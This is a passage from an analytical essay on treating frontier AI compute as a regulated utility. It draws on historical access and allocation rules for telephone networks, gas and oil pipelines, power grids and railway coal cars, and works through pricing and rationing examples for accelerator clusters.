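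The efficiencies lost would depend on which businesses the law separated. If it separated only models from the cloud, a possibility Narechania and Sitaraman allow for in a footnote, Google would keep the saving from designing its own accelerators, but DeepMind would have to pay an independent cloud provider's margin. Much of that payment would be a transfer between shareholders, but the higher price could lead DeepMind to use less compute than would be worthwhile. Chip designers and model researchers would also find it harder to plan together if they worked for different companies.

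Ramzanali argues that a split might even make shareholders richer, because investors often value conglomerates at less than the sum of their parts and some customers avoid buying from a competitor. Those gains are possible, but companies could already get them by splitting voluntarily. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have not done so, which suggests that their managers see larger benefits in staying together or enjoy market power that they would lose, though outsiders cannot easily tell which.

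Representative Pramila Jayapal recently proposed separating AI infrastructure from AI systems, with federal charters and safety testing (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from most securities business.

### Which layer to regulate

Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the duties most widely. Chip designers and manufacturers might have to serve customers equally while accelerators are scarce, and cloud providers would have to serve everyone at uniform public prices. Commercial data stores and models could face similar rules. Sitaraman presented the cloud and model parts of this plan to a US Senate forum in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2023), and also suggested licensing and know-your-customer rules. Ramzanali's 2025 bill regulates only the cloud.

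The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, also focuses on the cloud but wants a dedicated regulator. Its *Engineering the Cloud Commons* proposes access for anyone on fair terms, regular audits and stress tests, and the sale of the dominant companies' cloud businesses. For Europe, the institute's *Taming the Hyperscalers* calls for a fair-access obligation under a central EU body, and would accept functional separation, in which the cloud business stays in the same corporate group but runs independently.

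By October 2026, Sitaraman was treating the choice of which layer to regulate as separate from the choice of which duties to impose. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) describes public utilities as sharing a family resemblance. They are usually inputs to many other activities, services rather than tradable goods, and businesses where competition works poorly. Rented compute fits this description well. Accelerators fit less well because buyers can resell them, so the description gives less support to the 2024 suggestion of equal-service rules for chips. Yet those rules are the only part of these proposals that would address a cloud provider's inability to get enough accelerators from Nvidia.

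Some proposals concern access to models rather than compute. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a nondiscrimination rule for developers that sell access through an API. Its case study is Windsurf, a coding tool that lost access to Anthropic's Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it (Vanderbilt Law School, *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*). *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) also calls for preventing model providers from using price, speed or quality to hold back competing applications. Such a rule would help companies that build on other developers' models, but it would not help them get the compute to train their own.

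### Uniformity and capture

Common carriage is easiest to apply when everyone buys the same thing. Analysys Mason's *The European telecoms regulatory framework* (2024), which Amazon's cloud business commissioned, argues that telecoms regulation is a poor fit for the public cloud. Nie and colleagues reply that, unlike search results, cloud services need not be personalised, and that providers can meter computing power.

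A provider can meter chip-hours, but two developers who buy the same number at the same posted price may get very different results. If one developer's accelerators spend 40% of their time waiting for data because of a slower network, and the other's never wait, a run that takes three months on the faster network will take five on the slower one. Amazon alone lists more than 350 cloud products, which leaves plenty of room to argue about which customers are similarly situated.

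The variety of compute products would make regulation difficult, but does not rule it out. Railways carried thousands of kinds of goods, and regulators sorted them into classes with different rates. A regulator could start with a few standard products, such as a block of 10,000 accelerators with a specified network speed, and leave custom services unregulated. It would have to update the list often, because a standard based on the H100 would already be out of date.

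Trucking illustrates the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. From 1935, American truckers needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission for most routes, and established truckers could oppose a newcomer's application. Rates fell after Congress relaxed these rules in 1980. Sitaraman points out that utility law has always tried to help industries grow as well as restrain them, so a benefit to business does not by itself prove capture. But the truckers benefited at the expense of their customers and would-be competitors.

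The risk of favouring established companies is greatest for proposals that require permission to enter the market, such as Sitaraman's 2023 licensing idea and perhaps Jayapal's charters, depending on who would need one. Even Ramzanali's bill, which requires no licence, could have this effect. It would apply to providers of any size, on the grounds that small businesses have no meaningful role in the cloud market. But there are dozens of neoclouds, and the bill's ban on credits and discounts would deny them an obvious way to win customers from Amazon.

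The proposals also differ on who should be in charge. Ramzanali's 2025 bill relies on the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private lawsuits for triple damages. Nie and colleagues would start with state utility commissions, which know how to regulate rates but would struggle to set consistent terms for a cluster that serves customers nationwide. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency. An agency would be better at the detailed supervision these duties need, but a single regulator is easier to lobby than several enforcers and the courts.

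### Constitutional limits

In *Michigan Public Utilities Commission v. Duke* (1925), Michigan tried to treat a company that hauled car bodies under contract as a common carrier. The Supreme Court held that a legislature could not turn a private carrier into a common carrier simply by declaring it one, because that would take its property without compensation. Nine years later, in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Court upheld price controls on milk and abandoned the idea that only a fixed class of businesses could be regulated this way. It is uncertain how much of *Duke* survives, but the owner of a private cluster would certainly cite it against a duty to serve.

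That owner would also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organisers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Court held that this was a taking of property. A law that forced a developer to let a rival install servers in its building would look similar. Remote use of the developer's own accelerators is less clearly an entry onto property, although the developer can't use them while the rival does. The Court distinguished businesses already open to the public, so a public cloud would have a weaker claim. Even if a court did find a taking, the government could still require access if it ensured just compensation, and an access price close to the market rate might be enough.

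Cloud providers might also object that a duty to host customers such as Parler violates their freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's selection and arrangement of posts as expression. This argument looks weaker for training compute, because a provider renting out accelerators does not select content for an audience in a comparable way. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down net neutrality rules because existing law did not let the FCC regulate broadband as common carriage. That ruling was based on statute rather than the Constitution, so Congress could still pass a new law for compute.

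If a regulator also set prices, it could not make them confiscatory. The leading case is *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944). The commission had ordered Hope to cut its charges by about $3.6 million a year. It valued the company's interstate property at $33.7 million, based on its original cost, and allowed a return of 6.5%, or about $2.2 million. Hope argued that the property was now worth $66 million and should earn 8%, or about $5.3 million. The Court upheld the order. It held that the overall result matters more than the method, and that investors should be able to expect a return comparable to that of businesses with similar risks and high enough to maintain the company's credit and attract capital.

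Hope wanted the regulator to use current values because prices had risen. A cloud provider would probably want a valuation based on original cost, because computing gets cheaper. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, accelerators that cost $10 billion two years ago would cost about $5.9 billion to replace, even before allowing for wear. *Hope* permits either method, but the return would have to reflect the risk of obsolescence, so 6.5% might well be too low. Still, the Constitution would not guarantee the recovery of every bad investment. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Court let Pennsylvania exclude the cost of cancelled nuclear plants from electricity rates because the companies' overall returns remained adequate.

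A regulator also could not justify a loss-making price for Google's compute by pointing to Google's advertising profits. In *Brooks-Scanlon Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1920), Louisiana had ordered a lumber company to keep running an unprofitable railway, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not make the company use its lumber profits to cover the losses. The company could close the railway instead, and presumably a cloud provider could do the same with its cloud business if it could no longer cover its costs.

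## Open access in telephony, gas and electricity

American regulators have made telephone, gas and electricity companies open their networks to rivals. Each industry needed several rounds of rules because most owners also sold the calls, gas or power that their networks carried, which gave them a reason to serve rivals badly. A cloud provider with its own AI lab would have the same reason.

### Telephone lines and the computer business

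In the 1960s businesses began to use distant computers over telephone lines, and telephone companies wanted to sell computing too. They could have overcharged competing computer companies for lines, or used telephone profits to subsidise their own computing. The FCC addressed this problem in three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries, which began in 1966. It chose to "quarantine" data processing from the regulated telephone business, as Werbach puts it in *The Network Utility* (2011).

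The first set of rules let a telephone company sell data processing only through a separate affiliate with its own staff, accounts and equipment. The affiliate bought its lines at the same published prices and terms as its competitors, according to the website History of Computer Communications. A 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from selling data processing at all.

These rules tried to separate computers that ran the network from computers that customers used, as Cannon (2003) explains in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*. That distinction soon blurred, so in 1980 the FCC classified services instead. "Basic" service moved information unchanged, and "enhanced" service did something more with it. Any company that owned lines and sold enhanced services had to buy the basic transmission for those services at the published rate, and AT&T also had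 to sell them through a separate subsidiary. In 1986 the FCC tried to replace separate subsidiaries with accounting and equal-connection rules, but a federal appeals court twice found that the agency had not justified the change.

Cannon concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success. Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, agrees that they helped the web grow, though he thinks the FCC did this unintentionally. His agreement carries some weight because he is critical of most telecoms regulation. The FCC's task was also fairly simple, because it could compare what an affiliate paid with a published price.

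AT&T's treatment of customers' equipment was harder to police. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach other companies' devices to the network. AT&T responded by requiring a protective coupler, which, according to Jamison, it made expensive and hard to obtain. In 1975 the FCC adopted technical standards instead, and any registered device that met them could connect without a coupler.

The break-up of AT&T went further. The Justice Department sued in 1974, the parties settled in 1982, and in 1984 seven regional companies took over AT&T's local networks. They had to give every long-distance carrier connections as good as AT&T's, and they no longer had a long-distance business to protect. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to about 55% in ten years. The settlement also barred the regional companies from offering long-distance and information services, and they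 filed thousands of waiver requests. Jamison describes how the backlog of requests turned the supervising court into a slow regulator.

### Leasing the local network

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the local networks as well. It required local companies to connect with entrants' networks and to lease entrants parts of their own networks, called elements, at cost-based prices. An entrant might lease only the "loop", the wire from a customer to the local exchange, or also the switch that directs calls. The FCC decided which elements to include, mainly by asking whether going without them would "impair" an entrant's ability to offer service. As an incentive, Congress let the regional companies sell long-distance service to their local customers once they had satisfied the FCC that their networks were open.

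In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to choose a pricing method but rejected its first list, which had seven elements. The FCC had counted any increase in an entrant's costs as impairment and had ignored equipment available elsewhere. The Court gave the example of an entrant whose annual profit fell from 100% of its investment to 99%, which would earn less but could still offer the service.

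The FCC tried again and kept six of the seven elements. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (*USTA*, 2002), a federal appeals court objected that the FCC had applied a national rule to markets with very different amounts of competition, and had counted cost disadvantages that new companies face in almost any industry. In its third attempt, the FCC kept switches for homes and small businesses on the list but let state regulators make exceptions. In a second *USTA v. FCC* (2004), the same court held that the FCC could not hand that decision to the states, and it also threw out the national finding. The FCC then phased out the duty to lease those switches, though entrants could still lease ordinary copper loops.

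By the end of 2004 entrants served nearly a fifth of American telephone lines, about half of them over leased switches. Few of the best-known entrants lasted. AT&T, then a long-distance company trying to re-enter local service, stopped seeking residential customers within months of the 2004 ruling. SBC, one of the regional companies, bought it in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI soon afterwards. Covad, NorthPoint and Rhythms, which leased loops and installed their own broadband equipment, all went bankrupt in 2001, although Covad recovered.

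Jamison blames the leasing rules. Entrants could do little to distinguish themselves on someone else's network, and litigation delayed their revenue. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, argues in the same volume that the rules were necessary for competition. The bankruptcies don't settle the question, because they came during a general collapse in telecoms and internet shares. The 2004 ruling also ended leased switching before anyone could see whether AT&T and MCI would have moved their customers to equipment of their own. The competitors that lasted were mostly cable and mobile companies with their own networks. They still had to exchange calls with the local companies, so the duty to connect mattered longer than the duty to lease switches.

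Local companies probably got around the leasing rules most often by delaying entrants' orders. An entrant could not serve a new customer until the local company processed its order, and the failure that led to *Trinko* was in a system for handling such orders. State regulators responded by comparing how quickly local companies filled entrants' orders and their own, and some required the companies to pay automatically when their results were poor. The long-distance incentive helped only until the end of 2003, when the FCC finished approving the regional companies' entry into that market, state by state. A compute regulator could compare delivery times in the same way, but it would have no obvious new market to offer as a reward.

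### Gas pipelines become carriers

Interstate gas pipelines used to buy gas from producers and sell it to local gas companies at a regulated price that included delivery. In 1985, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order No. 436, which let a pipeline get general permission to carry other companies' gas if it carried everyone's without discrimination. The pipeline's customers could convert their rights to buy gas into rights to have the same volume carried. Gas that pipelines carried for others rose from 8% of their deliveries in 1984 to 79% in 1990, according to FERC's *Order No. 636* (1992).

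This success was incomplete because the rivals mostly had "interruptible" service, which a pipeline could suspend when space ran short. Pipelines gave their own gas "firm" service, with better access to storage. On average, they had reserved about 64% of peak-day capacity for their own sales, which made up less than a fifth of the gas they moved over the year. Columbia, one of the largest, had reserved 80% for sales that were 11% of its volume. On the three busiest days of the year, the pipelines' sales rose to about half of all deliveries, even though their gas usually cost more.

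FERC could see the problem because pipelines had to report their capacity and sales. Order 636 required them to sell gas near the wells, separately from delivery, and to give all gas the same quality of transport. Pipelines had to post available capacity on electronic bulletin boards, and customers could resell firm capacity they did not need. Most pipelines stopped selling gas, according to FERC's *Anna Cochrane* (2017), a podcast interview with a deputy director at the agency. Cochrane calls the order "widely considered a success". A federal appeals court upheld the restructuring in 1996.

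The pipelines had an unusual reason to leave the sales business, though. Many had signed long-term contracts to buy gas at prices that ended up far above the market, and FERC let them recover the cost of settling those contracts from their customers. A rule requiring Google to treat outside developers equally is unlikely, on its own, to make it give up DeepMind.

Cloud providers already sell cheap "spot" capacity that they can take back at short notice, similar to interruptible gas transport. A developer with only spot capacity could not count on finishing a long training run. A compute regulator would therefore have to check who had firm rights to a cluster, as well as how many chip-hours each customer used.

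### Who runs the power lines?

Before 1996, a generator that needed another company's power lines could ask FERC to order access. Although FERC had ordered access in 12 of the 14 cases it had decided under a 1992 law, it concluded in *Order No. 888* (1996) that case-by-case orders were too slow, because a generator could lose a sale while it waited.

FERC's Order 888 made about 166 utilities offer transmission under a standard tariff. Each utility had to use the same tariff for its own new wholesale purchases and sales of power, and charge separately for power and transmission. Its power traders had to get information about the lines from the same electronic system as outside customers. A companion order separated the staff who ran the grid from those who sold power. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department wanted an independent body to run the lines, but FERC thought its less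 drastic approach would be enough.

Three years later FERC (1999) changed its mind, observing in Order No. 2000 that the rules had not removed utilities' incentive to favour their own power plants. Customers complained that utilities understated the available capacity and ran information systems that were hard to use. Some customers feared retribution if they complained formally, and it was often impossible to tell afterwards whether a utility had refused service out of favouritism or for technical reasons. FERC encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines, but not necessarily ownership, to regional organisations with no interest in selling power.

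Moot points out in *Whither Order No. 888?* (2005) that nobody had measured how common discrimination was. He suspected that many disputes arose instead because FERC had never set clear rules for measuring or dividing up scarce capacity. Independent companies had built about 17,000 megawatts of power plants in the utility Entergy's service area, and its lines became congested. Entergy twice changed how it calculated available capacity, and both changes led to further disputes. Moot had represented Entergy in some of them, so his account deserves some caution. But he also notes that regional operators had similar disputes even though they had no power plants to favour.

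Moot cites the new plants as evidence that Order 888 attracted competitors, but the plants' owners complained that they could not get their power to customers, which weakens this evidence.

Order 888 also left utilities' service to their own retail customers, more than 60% of electricity demand, under state rules. Utilities could reserve lines for those customers' emergencies and future growth, then tell outsiders that the lines were full. In 2007 FERC tightened the tariff with Order No. 890, partly to reduce the room for discrimination by making the tariff more specific, according to FERC's *Preventing Undue Discrimination and Preference in Transmission Service* (2008). Regional operators had formed in much of the country by the time Moot wrote, but not in the Southeast, Northwest or Southwest.

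### Five comparisons with compute

| | Local telephone lines | Gas pipelines | Power lines | Frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | A customer's line comes with the customer | Usually, except at winter peaks | Usually, except on congested routes | Little while demand exceeds supply |
| Uniform service | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but capacity is hard to calculate | No: chips, networks and software differ |
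| Useful life | Decades | Decades | Decades | A few years |
| Choice of owners | Usually one | One or a few | Usually one | Several, but fewer for the largest clusters |
| Need to connect to the owner's network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In telephony and gas, access often used capacity that the owner no longer needed. A household that switched to a new phone company kept using the same line. A local gas company that began buying from a producer could convert its old rights to buy the pipeline company's gas into space on the pipeline. A new AI developer has to train a model before it has any users, so it brings no such capacity with it. If the cluster is full, it can only get compute by displacing someone else.

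Compute therefore most resembles the congested parts of the grid. Moot's advice to write clear allocation rules before imposing tougher penalties also suits compute. Idle accelerators should be easier to count than available grid capacity, which depends on power flows across the whole network. But a cloud provider could set aside machines as spares, or for its lab's expected growth, much as utilities reserved lines. The rules would have to limit both kinds of reservation.

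Resale worked for gas pipelines because a company moving gas along the same route could use another company's space. A developer could also sublet accelerators, but a tenant whose software runs only on Nvidia chips can't use spare TPUs. A resale rule would probably help most with blocks of standard Nvidia hardware.

The dispute over which telephone elements to share lasted eight years, and copper loops were still useful at the end of it. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, new accelerators would offer about eight times as much computing per dollar after eight years. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the AI industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes quickly. They may be right about general duties, such as charging an affiliate the published price. A detailed list of equipment to share would go out of date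 much sooner, and any regulator would have to settle individual disputes in weeks.

The 166 utilities under Order 888 mostly had separate territories, so a generator could seldom avoid its local utility, whereas a developer in Ohio can rent a cluster in Texas. This choice of suppliers makes a general duty to share compute harder to justify, for much the same reason that the appeals court faulted the FCC in 2002 for ignoring differences in competition. It also gives customers some protection against retaliation, if another supplier has spare capacity.

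The strongest reason for opening the older networks was that competitors needed to connect to them. A telephone company has little to sell if its customers cannot call anyone on the main network, and a power plant needs a grid to deliver its electricity. This reason does not apply to frontier compute, because a developer can train a model in one company's cluster and serve it from another's without connecting the two suppliers' systems.

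The case for an independent operator is weaker for private clusters than for electricity grids. FERC wanted regional grid operators partly because electricity spreads across connected lines, so one utility's decisions can overload another's equipment. An independent operator might stop a cloud provider from favouring its own lab, but it would bring no similar engineering benefit.

Order 888's requirement that owners use their own tariff is easier to apply to compute. A regulator could require a cloud provider's own lab to reserve accelerators under the same priority rules as outside developers, with the same information about availability. Like the rule on railways' coal cars, this rule would have to count the compute the lab already uses as well as its new orders.

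## How scarce compute would be allocated and priced

An owner that gives every customer the same priority still has to decide how to divide its compute when they ask for twice as much as it has. A duty to serve has little effect until someone sets how much each customer gets and what it pays. Railways faced this problem when they ran short of coal cars, and oil pipelines face it in any month when customers order more space than the pipeline has.

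### Coal cars

Soft-coal mines had no practical way to store coal, so a mine's daily output depended on how many cars the railway sent. Railways rated each mine by the number of cars it could fill in a day, and in a shortage they divided the available cars in proportion to the ratings. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a division by daily capacity in *United States v. New River Co.* (1924).

The leading cases concerned coal cars outside the common pool. Some mines and coal buyers owned private cars, and railways sent cars to chosen mines to fetch coal for their locomotives. The Illinois Central counted neither kind against a mine's share, so a favoured mine got its full share of the pool plus the extra cars. In 1908 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the railway to count them all. In *ICC v. Illinois Central* (1910), the Supreme Court rejected the railway's argument that the commission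 had no power over cars carrying the railway's fuel.

The commission had described how a favoured mine worked closer to capacity, which cut its cost per ton, and could keep a steadier workforce. The mine could then expand, earn a higher rating and claim more cars in the next shortage. A cloud provider's lab could gain similarly, since extra compute leads to better models, more revenue and larger requests for compute.

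The 1908 order still let a mine load every private or fuel car assigned to it, even if that exceeded its share. The commission later removed this exception for all railways, and the Supreme Court upheld the new rule in the *Assigned Car Cases* (1927). Justice Louis Brandeis gave the example of ten mines that can each fill 20 cars a day when only 100 cars are available, of which the railway owns 85 and one mine owns 15.

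If nobody counts the private cars, each of the ten mines gets 8.5 of the railway's 85 cars, and the mine with 15 private cars has 23.5 in all, more than it can fill. Under the 1908 order, that mine loads its own 15 and the other nine share the railway's 85, or about 9.4 each. Under the new rule, it may load only 10. The owner keeps its five surplus cars, so the other mines don't automatically gain, but if it leases them to the railway, every mine can have 10.

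Justice James McReynolds, in dissent, thought it foolish to make cars stand idle in a shortage. But the commission had found that many apparent car shortages were shortages of locomotives, track and terminals. In those cases, an extra private car left less hauling capacity for the other mines. The same question would arise if a developer installed its own accelerators in a cloud provider's building. The accelerators would leave less for other customers if the provider was short of power, but not if it was short only of chips.

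The ratings also limited how much mines could exaggerate their needs. According to the brief for the rule's challengers, mines generally ordered cars up to their full rating in a shortage, whether or not they had buyers for the coal. They could not order more. An AI developer has no such physical limit. A start-up that has never trained a model can ask for 100,000 accelerators as easily as 10,000.

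### Oil pipelines

Interstate oil pipelines in the United States are common carriers, and FERC ruled in 1984 that a pipeline could not turn away new customers just because it was full. Under this rule, which is stricter than the old one for innkeepers, a full pipeline has to cut existing customers' orders to make room. The industry calls this prorationing.

FERC's *Oil Pipeline Capacity Allocation Issues and Anomalous Conditions* (2022), a request for public comments, describes the two usual methods of allocating scarce pipeline capacity. A pro rata rule cuts every order by the same percentage. A history-based rule divides the space according to past shipments. Suppose a pipeline has room for 100 barrels, and two customers who shipped 900 and 300 barrels the previous year each order 100. The pro rata rule gives each customer 50, while the history-based rule gives them 75 and 25.

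Pro rata rules encourage customers to order more than they need. The National Energy Board's *Market Snapshot* (2018), from Canada's energy regulator at the time, calls the surplus "air barrels". *Unfinished Business* (2011), an article in the Energy Law Journal, gives an extreme example from North Dakota. In April 2011, 196 customers ordered 32.6 million barrels a day, more than a third of the world's oil production, on a system that could carry 185,000. The pipeline company, Enbridge, proposed a lottery among new customers whose shares would otherwise be too small to ship. Another pipeline in the area began penalizing customers who did not use the space they ordered. They had to pay for the space the first time, pay an additional penalty the second, and go without any space for a month the third.

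A history-based rule removes most of the reward for exaggerating but favours established customers, so FERC requires pipelines with such a rule to reserve space for newcomers. *Unfinished Business* reports that, as of 2011, FERC had never approved a reserve of less than 10%, although one pipeline's 2019 policy gave regular customers 95% of the space.

Past use can also be a poor guide to need. Airlines shipped much less jet fuel in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they complained that this left them with less pipeline space when passengers returned. In 2021 they asked FERC to give jet fuel priority on a pipeline to Reno's airport, but FERC refused because the airlines had not shown a public health emergency. A developer that spent a year rewriting its software instead of training large models could lose some of its compute allocation in the same way.

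Pipelines also reserve space for customers who sign long-term contracts. In 1996 FERC rejected a plan by Texaco that would have given contract customers priority on about 80% of a pipeline. It later became more willing to allow such priority on new or expanded pipelines, as long as everyone had a chance to sign up in a public "open season". In 2020 the pipeline company Medallion told FERC that reserving up to 90% of an expansion for contract customers, and at least 10% for the rest, followed precedent. In a case involving Shell, FERC let a pipeline rank competing contract requests by their net present value, which works rather like an auction.

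Canada's regulator refused a similar split on Enbridge's Mainline, which carries about 70% of the oil that western Canada can ship to market. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Decision in Brief* (2021) explains that the Mainline had always operated without contracts, so reserving up to 90% of its capacity under contract would have changed access suddenly and dramatically. This decision can be reconciled with the American one because customers who sign before a pipeline exists help to finance it, whereas Enbridge wanted to reserve space on an existing line without adding any.

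A 10% reserve might be too small to help a frontier developer. If a training run needs 35,000 accelerators, the cluster would need at least 350,000 for the reserve to be large enough. New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, so its reserve could support two such runs. In most other clusters, the reserve would mainly help universities and smaller companies.

### Dividing a full cluster

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators. The owner's affiliate requests 80,000, and three outsiders request 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000. The requests total 200,000, so a pro rata rule gives each customer half what it asked for. If a frontier run needs 35,000 accelerators for three months, only the affiliate, with 40,000, can train.

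If A then doubles its request to 120,000, it receives about 46,000 and the affiliate about 31,000. A can now train and the affiliate can't, although only the size of A's request has changed. The affiliate's obvious response is to inflate its own request, as the oil companies did in North Dakota.

| Method | Affiliate | A | B | C | Who can train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Affiliate |
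| Pro rata, after A doubles its request | 31,000 | 46,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 | A |
| Queue, with the affiliate first and A second | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | Affiliate |
| History (affiliate 70%, A 30%), with 10% for newcomers | 63,000 | 27,000 | 6,700 | 3,300 | Affiliate |
| Auction, with hourly bids of $5, $3, $4 and $2.50 | 80,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | Affiliate |
| Taking turns | 40,000 all year | 60,000 for six months | 60,000 for four months | 60,000 for two months | Everyone |

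Taking turns gives each customer as many accelerator-hours over the year as the original pro rata rule. Everyone can train because each customer gets all of the outsiders' compute during its turn, and a large run needs many accelerators at once. C's two months with 60,000 accelerators provide slightly more compute than the run requires, if the run can use the extra machines efficiently. But the last customer may wait ten months, by which time its rivals could have released better models.

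A queue is simple, but the affiliate is likely to know first when new accelerators will arrive. Customers may also join long before they need compute, to hold a place. A deposit would discourage this, and so would requiring customers to pay for whatever they receive. The payment requirement would also discourage A from doubling its request.

Such payments do less to restrain an affiliate. FERC's *Oil Pipeline Affiliate Committed Service* (2022) points out that an affiliate may not care what it pays its own pipeline, because the money stays within the group. FERC made the same point in 1982, writing that when an oil company overcharges itself, "that is just bookkeeping". A regulator would need to cap the affiliate's request directly, perhaps based on its past consumption.

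The affiliate's indifference to price also weakens auctions, but the group still loses $4 an hour if the affiliate outbids a company willing to pay that much. It might accept that loss to stop that company from training a competing model. The loss disappears if the owner sets a minimum price that no outsider can afford.

From 2003, Explorer, a fuel pipeline company, ran monthly auctions for priority on up to 10% of its available capacity, and all winners paid the same price. When Explorer tried to charge each winner the amount it had bid, FERC refused because customers would have paid different rates for the same service. Monthly rights would be too short for a frontier training run, so a compute auction would need to sell blocks that are large and long enough to be useful. It would also tend to favour the developers with the most money.

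A regulator could instead rank customers by purpose. Between 1920 and 1923, the Interstate Commerce Commission issued more than 30 emergency orders on coal cars, some of which gave priority to particular uses or destinations. A compute regulator might favour medical research or weather forecasting. But a cloud provider can't easily tell what a customer is training, while coal inspectors could see where a car was going. Ranking by purpose would therefore work best for a small reserve of compute, with applications and audits, and would be hard to apply to the whole market.

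An auction of large blocks, with a cap on the affiliate's share, is probably the least bad of these methods for frontier training. Bidders would have to pay more if they exaggerated their needs, and the cluster would not be split into pieces too small to be useful. Smaller customers would rarely win a block, so they would need a separate reserve.

### Three access prices

Suppose an hour on one accelerator costs the owner $2. Electricity and other running costs are $0.50, and the remaining $1.50 covers the chip, the building and a normal return on the investment. Outside customers would pay $3. For each hour it uses, the affiliate earns $6 from selling its model's output and has $1 of other costs, such as staff.

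A regulator could set the access price at full cost, $2, or let the owner charge the market price, $3. It could also use the efficient component pricing rule, which the economists William Baumol and Robert Willig developed. Under that rule, the owner recovers its direct cost of supplying the outsider plus the profit it gives up by doing so. If the outsider takes an hour from the affiliate, the group loses $6 of revenue but saves $1 of other costs and $0.50 of running costs, so it gives up $4.50 of profit. Adding the $0.50 direct cost of supplying the outsider makes the access price $5.

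| Access price | Profit of an outsider with the affiliate's revenue and other costs | Owner's loss compared with using the accelerator itself |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (full cost) | $3 | $3 |
| $3 (market price) | $2 | $2 |
| $5 (efficient component pricing rule) | $0 | $0 |

Pricing at **full cost** favours the outsiders who receive an allocation. Many others will get nothing, because more companies want an accelerator at $2 an hour than at $3. The winners could also sublet their accelerators at the market price, and a company with 20,000 of them would make about $175 million a year without training anything. The regulator would have to either accept that part of the subsidy goes to middlemen or ban resale, which would also stop customers from passing on compute they no longer need.

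The best-known version of cost-based pricing is TELRIC, short for total element long-run incremental cost. The FCC adopted it in 1996 for the parts of telephone networks that local companies had to lease to rivals, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002). TELRIC bases prices on the cost of providing the service with the most efficient technology available now, regardless of what the owner originally paid.

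This choice matters a great deal for accelerators. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, the $1.50 of capital cost falls to about $0.89 after two years, and the access price falls from $2 to $1.39. An owner can recover its investment only if the regulator offsets this decline by allowing a higher price while the chip is new. Otherwise the owner has less reason to build.

The market price leaves the owner with a profit of $1 an hour above full cost. It requires much less accounting, and a customer who no longer needs an accelerator gains little by holding on to it. But this price doesn't make compute cheaper. Its main benefit to outsiders is that the owner can't refuse them, or quote them $10 an hour, on the grounds that they compete with its lab.

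**The efficient component pricing rule** protects the owner completely. Its supporters say it also allocates the accelerator to the most efficient user. An outsider with other costs of $0.80 can pay $5 and still make $0.20, while one with other costs of $1.20 would lose money and stay away. The rule's price is also the point above which a price squeeze begins, since at more than $5 even an equally efficient outsider would lose money.

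But the affiliate's $6 may include monopoly profit, which the rule would preserve. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted this kind of pricing under the country's competition law in 1994, in a dispute between the telephone companies Telecom and Clear. The FCC rejected it two years later and barred regulators from including forgone profits in the price of leased telephone lines.

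The rule fits compute even less well because the forgone profit depends on who would otherwise have used the accelerator. If the outsider displaces a customer paying $3, the rule gives an access price of $3. If the accelerator would have stood idle and the outsider takes no sales from the affiliate, the price is $0.50. A cloud provider would therefore have an incentive to claim that the outsider always displaces its own lab. Training also earns no revenue until the model goes on sale, and many experiments never lead to a product, so the regulator would have to guess what an hour of the lab's research was worth.

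Users of AI models may gain little from any of these prices at first. A full cluster doesn't produce more output just because someone else operates it, so cheaper access mainly moves profit from the owner to the outsider. Users benefit if the outsider builds a better model or uses the accelerators more efficiently, or if competition eventually increases supply.

### Prices and contracts in 2026

A regulator that wanted to use the market price would have trouble determining it. Epoch AI attributes the rise in rental prices in early 2026 mainly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI. But those deals are private, and the few figures that have become public suggest very different prices.

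OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from around 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly $1.75 to $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, depending on how quickly the capacity arrived. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 an hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but nobody outside the companies knows how large a part. At $3 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 570,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

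Smaller customers' prices are hard to compare too. Ramzanali describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google customise what each customer pays through credits and private discounts for committed spending. A regulator would have to see the contracts and adjust for their length, any advance payment and the type of chip.

Long-term contracts also limit what an access rule could do. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new capacity, to be delivered over several years. A rule that respected such agreements would leave newcomers to compete for whatever capacity the providers had not already promised. To have much effect, such a rule would have to follow the example of American pipelines and reserve part of each new site before the owner signed long-term contracts for the rest.

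### Equal hours, unequal compute

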